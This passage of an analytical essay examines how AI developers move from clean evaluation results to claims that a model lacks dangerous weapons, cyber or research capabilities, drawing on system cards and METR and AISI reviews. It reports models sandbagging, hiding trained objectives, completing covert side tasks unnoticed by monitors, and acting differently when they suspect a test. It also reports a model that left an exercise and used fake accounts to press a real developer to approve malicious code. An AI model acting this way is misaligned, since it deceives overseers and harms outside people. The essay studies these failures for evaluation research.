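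These four conditions establish only that "not A" follows from the theory. For "not A" to be true of the world, a fifth is needed:

5. The theory is true, including any assumption that its information is complete.

Anyone who wants the same certainty that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability needs a counterpart to each of the five.

The forgotten flight, the unrecorded gluten and the bus entered at `midday` all violate condition 5. The railway search that stopped after 20 links violates condition 3 because it could not find longer routes. For a consistent Horn database, the closed-world assumption always satisfies condition 1, since it adds a negation for every atomic statement that the database does not entail. It does this whether an airline database is perfect or missing half its flights. Only the perfect database satisfies condition 5, and the airline has to compare its database with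 the flights it actually operates to find out which kind it has.

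## How an evaluation report moves from a clean result to a claim of absence

An AI developer has no complete list of what a model can do, as an airline has of its flights, so it relies on scenarios, tests and expert opinion instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, covers every step from the feared disaster to the decision to release the model. Anthropic assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could help a well-funded team develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon, and concluded that the model "does not cross" its threshold for that ability. To accept this conclusion, a reader has to accept an assumption at nearly every step.

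### Threat scenarios and proxy tasks

Testing starts from a threat scenario, a description of who might do serious harm with the model and how. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, the model significantly helps people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon. In CB-2, it replaces the experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon, each of whom Anthropic describes as "one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

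CB-2 assumes that the shortage of these experts is the main obstacle for such teams. If practical laboratory work were just as great an obstacle, a model that could coach technicians through it could be dangerous without replacing any leading specialist, and tests designed around CB-2 might not show the danger. Adding facts could not correct this mistake, just as it could not correct the missing rule in the program about who is British. Google DeepMind drew its weapons scenarios for Gemini 3 Pro from published literature, case studies, surveys of experts and its own staff's judgement. It called the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

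One of Anthropic's proxies was a crop-protection exercise. Five biologists with PhDs, working with specialists in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a fictional engineered plant disease. Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design Group, wanted to know whether biologists with a model could match leading specialists. Treating the result as evidence about weapons assumes that a model narrows the gap between these groups about as much when the task is to plan an attack as when it is to plan a defence. Other proxies were automated. In one, the model had to design RNA sequences, a task that 57 people at the forefront of machine learning for biology had also attempted.

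Anthropic has lost confidence in one of its older proxies, which tests whether a model can design DNA that gets past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. The automatic scoring can reject designs that might work and accept designs that would not, so it is neither complete nor sound, as logicians use those terms for a proof search. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, but these scoring flaws mean the low result is not very reassuring. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

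### Elicitation and trials

A model that refuses a task gets the same score as a model that cannot do it. Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, without safeguards against harmful requests, for its expert red-teaming and several automated tests. This version came from an earlier point in training, and it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic describes it as representative of the final model and believes the refusals did not significantly affect its conclusions. If either judgement is wrong, the released model could be more capable than these tests showed.

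The experts generally had web search, research tools and a setting in which the model reasons at length before answering. Some of Anthropic's own scientists also tried to design a harmful agent with the model's help, and found that they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that produced useful answers. This supports Anthropic's verdict to some extent, since the model did not replace their expertise. But it also means that the results depend on who asks the questions, and a more skilful group might have got more useful answers.

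How long evaluators keep trying also matters. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its September release and used five tasks to study whether the model might dramatically speed up AI research. Ten days may be plenty for a task that the model either completes or does not, but nobody knows how many days are enough to find the best way to prompt the model and equip it with tools.

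### Scores, thresholds and earlier models

Anthropic's experts rated the model's help with weapons on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could provide. Two chemists found the help comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. With ratings this far apart, a different panel could easily have given a different impression. The biologists' median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated any Anthropic model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

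The crop exercise was less reassuring. Teams with specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the other biologists, and the best team of non-specialists beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with Frontier Design Group that non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. The exercise did not show that the model can replace a world-leading weapons expert, but the result was not clean. Testers found that the model had few new ideas, judged strategy poorly, misjudged the reliability of its own answers, and made mistakes that only people with significant expertise would catch, and Anthropic based its negative verdict on these weaknesses.

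For CB-1, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a virology quiz with images, the model scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic concluded from these and other results that the model's capabilities "may cross" the CB-1 threshold. The caution is right, because doing well on a proxy does not prove that a model can help with the real task. Poor results on a proxy are also inconclusive, yet for CB-2 Anthropic wrote "does not cross" rather than "may not cross".

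In a test of planning and running covert influence campaigns, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy to tell strong models apart and its targets were simulated people. That is a fair reason for doubt, since simulated people may be easier to sway than real ones. But a low score would still have given some reassurance, so if high scores are treated as inconclusive, the test can no longer count as evidence of a problem.

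Developers also compare a new model with earlier ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic argues that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Mythos 5.1, in turn, showed modest gains over Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 had described the CB-2 verdict on that model as much less clear than the verdicts on earlier models. Some of that doubt therefore applies to the later verdicts too, since several modest gains could together bring a model to CB-2 even if no single gain seems large enough to do so.

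A comparison with an earlier model can replace a test. For models that do not advance the frontier, Anthropic may omit uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with a model than without it, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. In July, it wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 but with stronger safeguards. An overall ranking can miss a single dangerous skill at which the newer model is better.

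### The verdict on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again judged that its model had not crossed CB-2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Each team worked for 16 hours on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that people without it would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days to reproduce those made with Opus 5.5.

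No report to date has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing only superficially relevant research or overestimating how new minor variations were. It concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and doing computational analysis but bad at recognising what was new or important.

The feasibility scores are the best evidence for Anthropic's verdict, since an unworkable plan is of little use. They are also the results most likely to improve with more time, and a real weapons team could take months. The participants also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools. If the tools lowered some of the scores, a team with better tools might have produced better plans.

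Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2. He considers the results a modest improvement on earlier ones and thinks it unlikely that such a small step took the model past the threshold. But he expects somebody will one day find a way around the weaknesses these models share, and writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." He also wants Anthropic to explain what score would have changed its verdict.

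His worry is plausible because Anthropic's argument depends so much on those weaknesses. Suppose a model knows enough to plan a weapon but cannot tell its good ideas from its bad ones. Someone could remove that obstacle without changing the model by finding a reliable way to sort the ideas, perhaps with a second model as a critic. Feasibility scores might then stay at 3 for several generations of models and suddenly jump, and a developer that had watched only the scores would have had no warning.

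Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's other important negative finding, which concerns AI research. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams or dramatically accelerate it. In the cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it argued that it had not seen a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, shortly before Mythos 5.2 came out, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If a doubling is the test, 1.9 is just below it, but a range that extends to 3 does not rule out a true figure of 2 or more.

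The system card for Mythos 5.2 also contains a summary by METR (2026), which covers full automation and is more guarded: "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely". METR made these observations on 23 September, before completing the assessment that produced the figure of 1.9. That assessment drew on much more internal information. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

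Mowshowitz had made a broader complaint earlier in the year, in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He approved of the decision to release that model but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. The essay that recounts Meta's failed cybersecurity tests makes a similar complaint about AI companies in general.

According to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The notes add that assessing Mythos Preview involved judgement calls because the model had reached the top of the scale on many tests. An overall assessment suits the evidence better than a yes or no, but gives outsiders less to check. Mowshowitz describes the method as collecting a lot of data and then going by "vibes",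 though he thinks the resulting decisions are mostly good.

### The wording of a negative

Reports express negatives in several ways, and one way to compare their strength is to ask what would make each of them false:

| Wording | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| "We cannot rule it out" | The tests did rule it out |
| "We observed none" | The testers' own records contain a case |
| "The model is below the threshold" | Somebody, with whatever tools, gets the model to do what the threshold describes |
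| "We have ruled it out" | The same, or evidence too weak to exclude it |
| "The model lacks the capability" | Somebody gets the model to show the capability to any useful degree |

Only the last three are claims of absence. A developer that writes "we cannot rule it out" admits that the question is open. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 did this on whether the model could help people with weapons. "We observed none" describes only the test results, and it can be true of a dangerous model if the tests were poor.

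"Ruled out" is a strong claim about the quality of the evidence, while "lacks the capability" is a strong claim about how little the model can do. A model can be below a high threshold and still be quite helpful, as the biologists' ratings of Mythos 5.1 show.

Anthropic's cards often report that a problem was not observed. Its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 "did not find any instances of sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test, or of long-term strategic deception. In the same card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing secret side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This is compatible with the first finding but makes it less reassuring. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote: "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." A hurried reader could easily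 take this to mean that the model cannot develop them.

Anthropic's firmest statements are about thresholds. Its summary of findings for Mythos 5.1 covers four threat scenarios and gives a negative verdict on two, new weapons and automated research. The model "does not cross" one threshold, and the other scenario is "not applicable". On known weapons, Anthropic finds it difficult to be fully confident either way and conservatively treats the model as capable. It considers the fourth scenario, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, applicable. Anthropic does not claim in any of the four verdicts that the model "lacks the capability".

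Google DeepMind uses several levels, so it can report more than yes or no. According to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, Gemini 3.1 Pro has reached Google's alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness.

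Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers all its models together, is the most thoroughly hedged of these documents. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims are weaker, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they rest on separate evidence, but they support it much less if a single blind spot affects them all. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The report also updated the thresholds for automated AI research and for new weapons, so "below the threshold" may mean different things in a July card and a September one.

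### What happens to the hedges

In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic hedges each of two judgements in one place but not in another. In the executive summary, it says it holds its judgement about new weapons "with some uncertainty", but it omits this caveat from the later paragraph that announces the finding. For known weapons, the caveat is missing from the summary instead. There, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", although it later writes only that the model may have them. This overstates the danger, which is a safer mistake than understating it.

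Anthropic also states in the findings section that all the evaluations there ran on the final version of the model. Two pages later, it explains that several scores came from the earlier helpful-only version. A reader who stopped at the findings would not learn that an assumption connects the two versions.

Findings from outside testing can lose their qualifications in the same way. In the executive summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with" its verdict on AI research. In its own summary, METR warns that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Both statements are accurate, but someone who read only the first could think METR had confirmed that the model was below Anthropic's threshold.

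The public announcement is shorter still. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR and Frontier Design as outside evaluators that tested the model before release. The one-sentence summary of a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 5.5, Says Delivers Performance Comparable To Fable 5.1* (2026) repeats this without mentioning what the two groups looked for or found. Anthropic did keep one hedge in its announcement, writing that its alignment testing "still has limits".

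### The decision to release

Anthropic's decisions about access are more cautious than its written verdicts. It judged that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 but still restricted access to biology research that could be used for good or harm, as it had for Mythos 5, and it did the same with Opus 5.5. A developer that fully believed its own negative verdict would not need such protection. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards as the reason Anthropic can offer Fable 5.2 to all users. Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, is available only to organisations that apply for access.

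These safeguards reduce the harm that a mistaken verdict could do, but part of the evidence that they work is also a failure to find a problem. For both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that it had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. So the case for release rests partly on testers having found neither the dangerous ability nor a critical jailbreak. The worst outcome would require them to have missed both. That is less likely than either mistake alone, unless the two have a common cause, such as testers being less inventive than the attackers they imitate.

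A positive finding is much easier to justify than a claim of absence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reported that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Successful attacks can establish this, so OpenAI did not have to assume that its tests would have found everything. OpenAI strengthened its protections and, before the launch, planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first.

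ConductAtlas reports that under Google DeepMind's procedure for critical capabilities, staff must write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and that a governance body must approve it before the model becomes generally available. The safety case could list every assumption described here, from the threat scenario to the final score, so the governance body could question each one.

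Tests can also change after the decision to release a model. In GPT-6 Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026), a changelog entry for 22 September, nearly three weeks after the release, records that OpenAI had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions. Improving a test is sensible, but the new results could not have informed the decision to release.

### The two inferences side by side

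The timetable program and the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 have corresponding parts:

| | Logic program | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded facts | The program's facts and rules | Transcripts, scores and expert ratings |
| Query | Does anything leave for York at noon? | Can the model replace a world-leading weapons specialist? |
| Search | Prolog tries every fact and rule that matches | Experts and automated tests try selected tasks, prompts and tools |
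| What counts as failure | Every branch ends without a proof | Testing ends and the developer judges that the results fall short of the threshold |
| Closure assumption | The program covers every departure | The tests would have revealed the capability if the model had it |
| Conclusion | Nothing leaves for York at noon | The model does not cross the threshold |

The main difference is that finite failure requires exhausting a defined search, whereas a red team stops when its time or money runs out.

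A larger budget helps, but it does not make an open-ended search exhaustive. The railway program that stopped after 20 links would never have needed more than 49. No one knows the equivalent limit for a red team, because there is no complete list of the prompts, tools and training methods that people might try on a model. The biologists in the crop exercise stopped after 16 hours, so we can't tell from their results whether a missing plan needed 17 hours or could not have been produced in any amount of time.

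## Could the test have found the capability?

No AI evaluation can be complete in the way a proof search can, so testers have to estimate how likely the test was to reveal the dangerous capability if the model had it.

A test's sensitivity is the probability that it will find a capability in a model that has it. Failing to find the capability is good evidence that the model lacks it if the test would find it in 19 of every 20 models that have it, but almost no evidence if the test would find it in only one of the 20.

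### Getting too little out of a model

Weak prompts are the simplest reason for a misleadingly low score. A model that has to answer a hard question immediately will often get it wrong, but it might find the answer if the prompt let it reason first. Missing tools also lower scores. A human expert looking for a flaw in a program would run it, inspect the computer's memory and try again. If the model can only read the code, the test measures a much narrower skill.

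A refusal can also be mistaken for inability. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes a passage in which Anthropic acknowledges that models before Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes refused to take part in AI safety research, especially in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

The strongest form of elicitation is further training. Testers can fine-tune a model on examples of the task, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding. Both methods take money and access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so evaluators often use neither. Someone who stole the weights could use either. When METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 was bad at concealing its reasoning, it wrote that the evidence was limited and that Anthropic had not used reinforcement learning or fine-tuning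 to see how much better the model could get.

The two organisations also disagreed about a score on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a private place to reason and called the result an "approximate upper bound" on what the model could do with the best elicitation. METR expected additional training to raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide side tasks, but slightly more suspicious that Anthropic's other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

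### Scores that rose when testers tried harder

The cybersecurity tests on which performance rose from 5% to 100% came from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that Meta published in 2024. In one set of tasks, a model receives the source code of a small program and has to find an input that makes the program overflow its memory. Meta's testers did little more than show the model the code and ask for the input. In *Project Naptime*, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, gave the model a code browser, a debugger for watching the program run and a Python interpreter for calculations. They also let it reason at length and make several independent attempts. GPT-4 Turbo then solved every overflow task. On a harder set involving more advanced kinds of memory corruption, its score rose from 24% to 76%.

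Glazunov and Brand changed several things at once, so their headline result does not show how much of the gain came from the tools and how much from the extra attempts. This hardly matters for judging Meta's test, because an attacker can have both.

A test can miss a capability because it stops the model too early. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI had models attack simulated networks, including a company network that took 32 steps to compromise. The researchers varied how many tokens (short chunks of text) a model could read and write before it had to stop. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and doing so took no special skill. The gains had not levelled off at 100 million, so even the higher limit did not show the most the models could do.

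A test can be too easy as well as too short. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper bound with these tasks alone. It still judged that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the general trend in capabilities and a little information from Anthropic. METR had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. These are reasonable grounds for "probably", though better elicitation might correct some of those mistakes.

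The evidence on Opus 4.6 was thinner. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees to show that the model could not work autonomously at a dangerous level. METR did not think such a survey would reliably catch a new capability as it emerged. METR also wanted falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. An outsider could have tried to disprove a prediction that Opus 4.6 would fail a specific task.

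### Planting a problem to see whether testers find it

A laboratory that tests drinking water for lead can check its method by adding a known amount of lead to one sample. If the test misses the added lead, negative results from the other samples aren't evidence that the water is free of lead. The sample with added lead is called a positive control, and AI evaluators can use positive controls too.

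AISI tested an automated monitor that searches transcripts for models cheating on tests. It ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how often the monitor overlooked cheating. Because the monitor might still miss cases, AISI presented its counts as lower bounds. That caution is appropriate, also because examples found by people are likely to be the kinds of cheating that people notice. The monitor's miss rate on subtler kinds could be much higher.

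Anthropic obtained a positive control by accident. During cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models had broken into real outside systems because a misconfiguration connected a supposedly closed simulation to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three such incidents in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

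Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the four makes this search much better evidence than an untested one, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The four were also alike, since all happened in evaluations built by one outside partner. Claude would never have reviewed an incident that left none of the signs the initial scan looked for.

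### Models with hidden objectives

Researchers can also plant a problem in the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use in training. For example, the model had learned from invented documents that these scorers give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and it added chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it. Further training taught the model to hide its objective. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with it.

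The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The result is encouraging for a developer that audits its own model, but less so for outside evaluators, who often have about as much access as the fourth team. One model and four teams are too few to estimate a reliable detection rate for either group.

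A later AISI experiment, announced in December 2025, tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, with less success. One team of researchers fine-tuned five models, training some of them to do badly under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that the second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the ordinary ones. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task, however, was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance.

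The same training sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been holding back. This hardly matters to a developer who only wants to know whether the model can do the task, because the higher score is the relevant one either way, but it causes false alarms for an auditor checking whether the model was concealing something. Kaur shows that an attack that succeeds equally often on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate. Evaluators therefore need negative controls, which are models known to be free of the problem, as well as positive ones.

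### Do planted problems resemble natural ones?

Sensitivity to a planted problem is useful only if testers would find a natural one about as easily. Natural problems are probably harder to find. Researchers who plant an objective can describe it in a sentence, so they know exactly what counts as finding it. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the training data also contained documents describing the biases that the model exploited, and the successful teams could search them. A flaw that develops unplanned in ordinary training may have no short description and no document that mentions it.

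Jordan Taylor of AISI, writing in a personal capacity, thinks auditors can usually find hidden goals that researchers have designed, if the model is aware of them. But Taylor suspects present conditions may be "easy-mode" compared with what is coming, mainly because models are getting better at subversion and at tasks that people struggle to follow.

Planted problems can also be unrealistically hard to find, since researchers may train a model specifically to keep its secret. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters in *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. An AI agent investigating the models did better when they had learned the behaviour from invented documents than when they had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made the behaviour harder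 to find. A detection rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of test, behaviour and planting method. Anyone who applies it to a natural flaw is assuming that the flaw resembles the planted one, but nobody knows which planted flaws natural ones resemble.

Natural problems discovered in other ways avoid this difficulty. If a model misbehaves in use or in someone else's experiment, its developer can check whether the pre-release assessment caught the behaviour. METR did this for Opus 4.6 and found some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. It inferred that the assessment might also have missed other behaviours of similar severity, and perhaps some worse ones.

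### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that the model pursues consistently. It also claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. Together, these claims form an argument that the model lacks such goals. METR agreed with the first claim but marked itself "uncertain" on the second, so it was not sure that Anthropic would have found such goals if they had been there.

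METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It also complained that Anthropic had not indicated what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would have counted against its claim. Without such a standard, it is hard to tell what the assessment was supposed to detect.

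*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of the August risk report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

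If the methods might miss a higher risk, they could have produced much the same findings whether the risk was low or high. The findings then add little support for the verdict, which rests mostly on the models' limited capabilities. The argument from limited capabilities may well be correct, but it depends on capability tests, which can fail to elicit what a model can do, and it gets weaker as models get stronger. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

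Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages but did neither. METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In both reviews, the reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk but doubted part of the case for it.

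### When the model suspects a test

AI evaluators have to consider that a model might answer differently if it infers that someone is checking it. Logicians never had this problem, because the flights in a database and the facts in a Prolog program do not depend on whether anyone queries them or why. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* uses its title term for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, and describes two ways this ability can distort results. A model may underperform on a capability test, or it may present itself as safer and more cooperative than it is.

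Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave rates of such suspicion of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models that had undergone reinforcement learning. In the testing behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the model voicing such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

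These rates come from different tests, so they do not form a clear trend. Suspicion alone also doesn't invalidate a result, because a model might consider that it is in a test and then dismiss the idea, or behave as it would have anyway. But in experiments that changed models' awareness of being tested, Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers reduced this awareness and fell when they added it. In those experiments, at least, awareness made the models look better than they otherwise would have.

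A dispute between Anthropic and AISI shows how hard this question is to resolve in a particular case. In August, AISI reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. These included using fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

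Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved them, or they may have realised they were being evaluated. The results fit both explanations. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but may not if it came from the models recognising the evaluation.

Testers cannot solve the problem just by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test. For one set of case studies, Anthropic mainly chose transcripts without any such remark, and it warned that this was "far from enough" to rule out subtler awareness. The essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a Mythos model that acted as though it recognised a test without showing this in its written reasoning. Rates based on what models write therefore probably underestimate how often they recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to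 grow, because more capable models should be better at concealing their awareness.

New scenarios may not help much either. Anthropic argued that it had largely dealt with the risk for Opus 4.6 by generating new test scenarios for each run. Some were honeypots, situations that might tempt a misaligned model to misbehave. METR replied that models can probably recognise these scenarios as artificial, even if they have never seen them before. By August, Anthropic's risk report listed among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than the company believed.

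### Why claims about propensity suffer most

A car's top speed is the same whether or not the driver knows it is being measured, as long as the driver accelerates fully, but knowing can change how fast the driver chooses to go. Readings taken beside a large, visible speed camera may be accurate but still poor evidence of how fast people drive on the rest of the road, and taking more readings from the same spot would not help.

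A model that recognises a capability test still shows testers what it can do, unless it holds back. In AISI's sandbagging experiment, where models did hold back, a little training recovered the hidden abilities. Recognition is harder to deal with when testers want to measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it takes the situation to be real. If the model suspects a test in nearly every trial, testers have almost no relevant observations. Further training doesn't solve this, because it can change the tendency they want to measure.

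A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access and that its assignment was to break into systems, but the systems were real. A model that would never knowingly attack a stranger's computer might do so if it believed the computer was simulated, and the result would then overstate its tendency to cause harm deliberately.

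Ordinary use is the most natural place to look for unaffected behaviour, and METR relied on it when it cited Opus 4.6's weeks of public use without a major incident. But that evidence also depends on somebody noticing what went wrong. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in an evaluation in January 2026, before METR wrote its review in March. Anthropic did not discover it until August.

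## How much evidence a clean result carries

Suppose a developer sends a model 520 harmful prompts, as many as there are in AdvBench, and gets no harmful output. This is some evidence that the model is safe, provided the test had some chance of finding a problem. The popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong for any such test. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used it in 2002 about the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a more careful claim, which is often right, that failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it.

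### The slogan and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how much a result should change someone's beliefs. In its simplest form, it uses odds, the probability that the problem is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

> odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a clean result is the probability of that result if the problem is present, divided by its probability if the problem is absent. A ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds that the problem is present, and a smaller ratio lowers them.

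If a test finds a dangerous capability in 19 of every 20 models that have it and never raises a false alarm, 5% of dangerous models and all safe models get a clean result. The likelihood ratio, dangerous to safe, is therefore 0.05. After a clean result, someone who initially put the probability of danger at 50% should lower it to about 5%. If the test finds the capability in only one of every 20 models that have it, the ratio is 0.95 and the probability drops to about 49%.

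Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, proves that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false whenever finding something would have counted as evidence. A test either finds something or it doesn't, so for any model the probabilities of those two outcomes add up to 100%. If a dangerous model is more likely than a safe one to produce a harmful output in the test, it must be less likely to produce a clean result. The probability of a clean result from a dangerous model, divided by the probability of one from a safe model, is therefore below 1, so a clean result is some evidence of safety.

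The proof assumes that somebody searched, was not already certain of the answer and took everything they knew into account. Stephens illustrates the last condition with a cabin in the snow. If there are no bear tracks outside, a bear has probably not visited. But if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, the snow would look the same either way, so the absence of tracks is not evidence. Similarly, a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them can hide its own problems, so its results would be clean whether or not it was safe.

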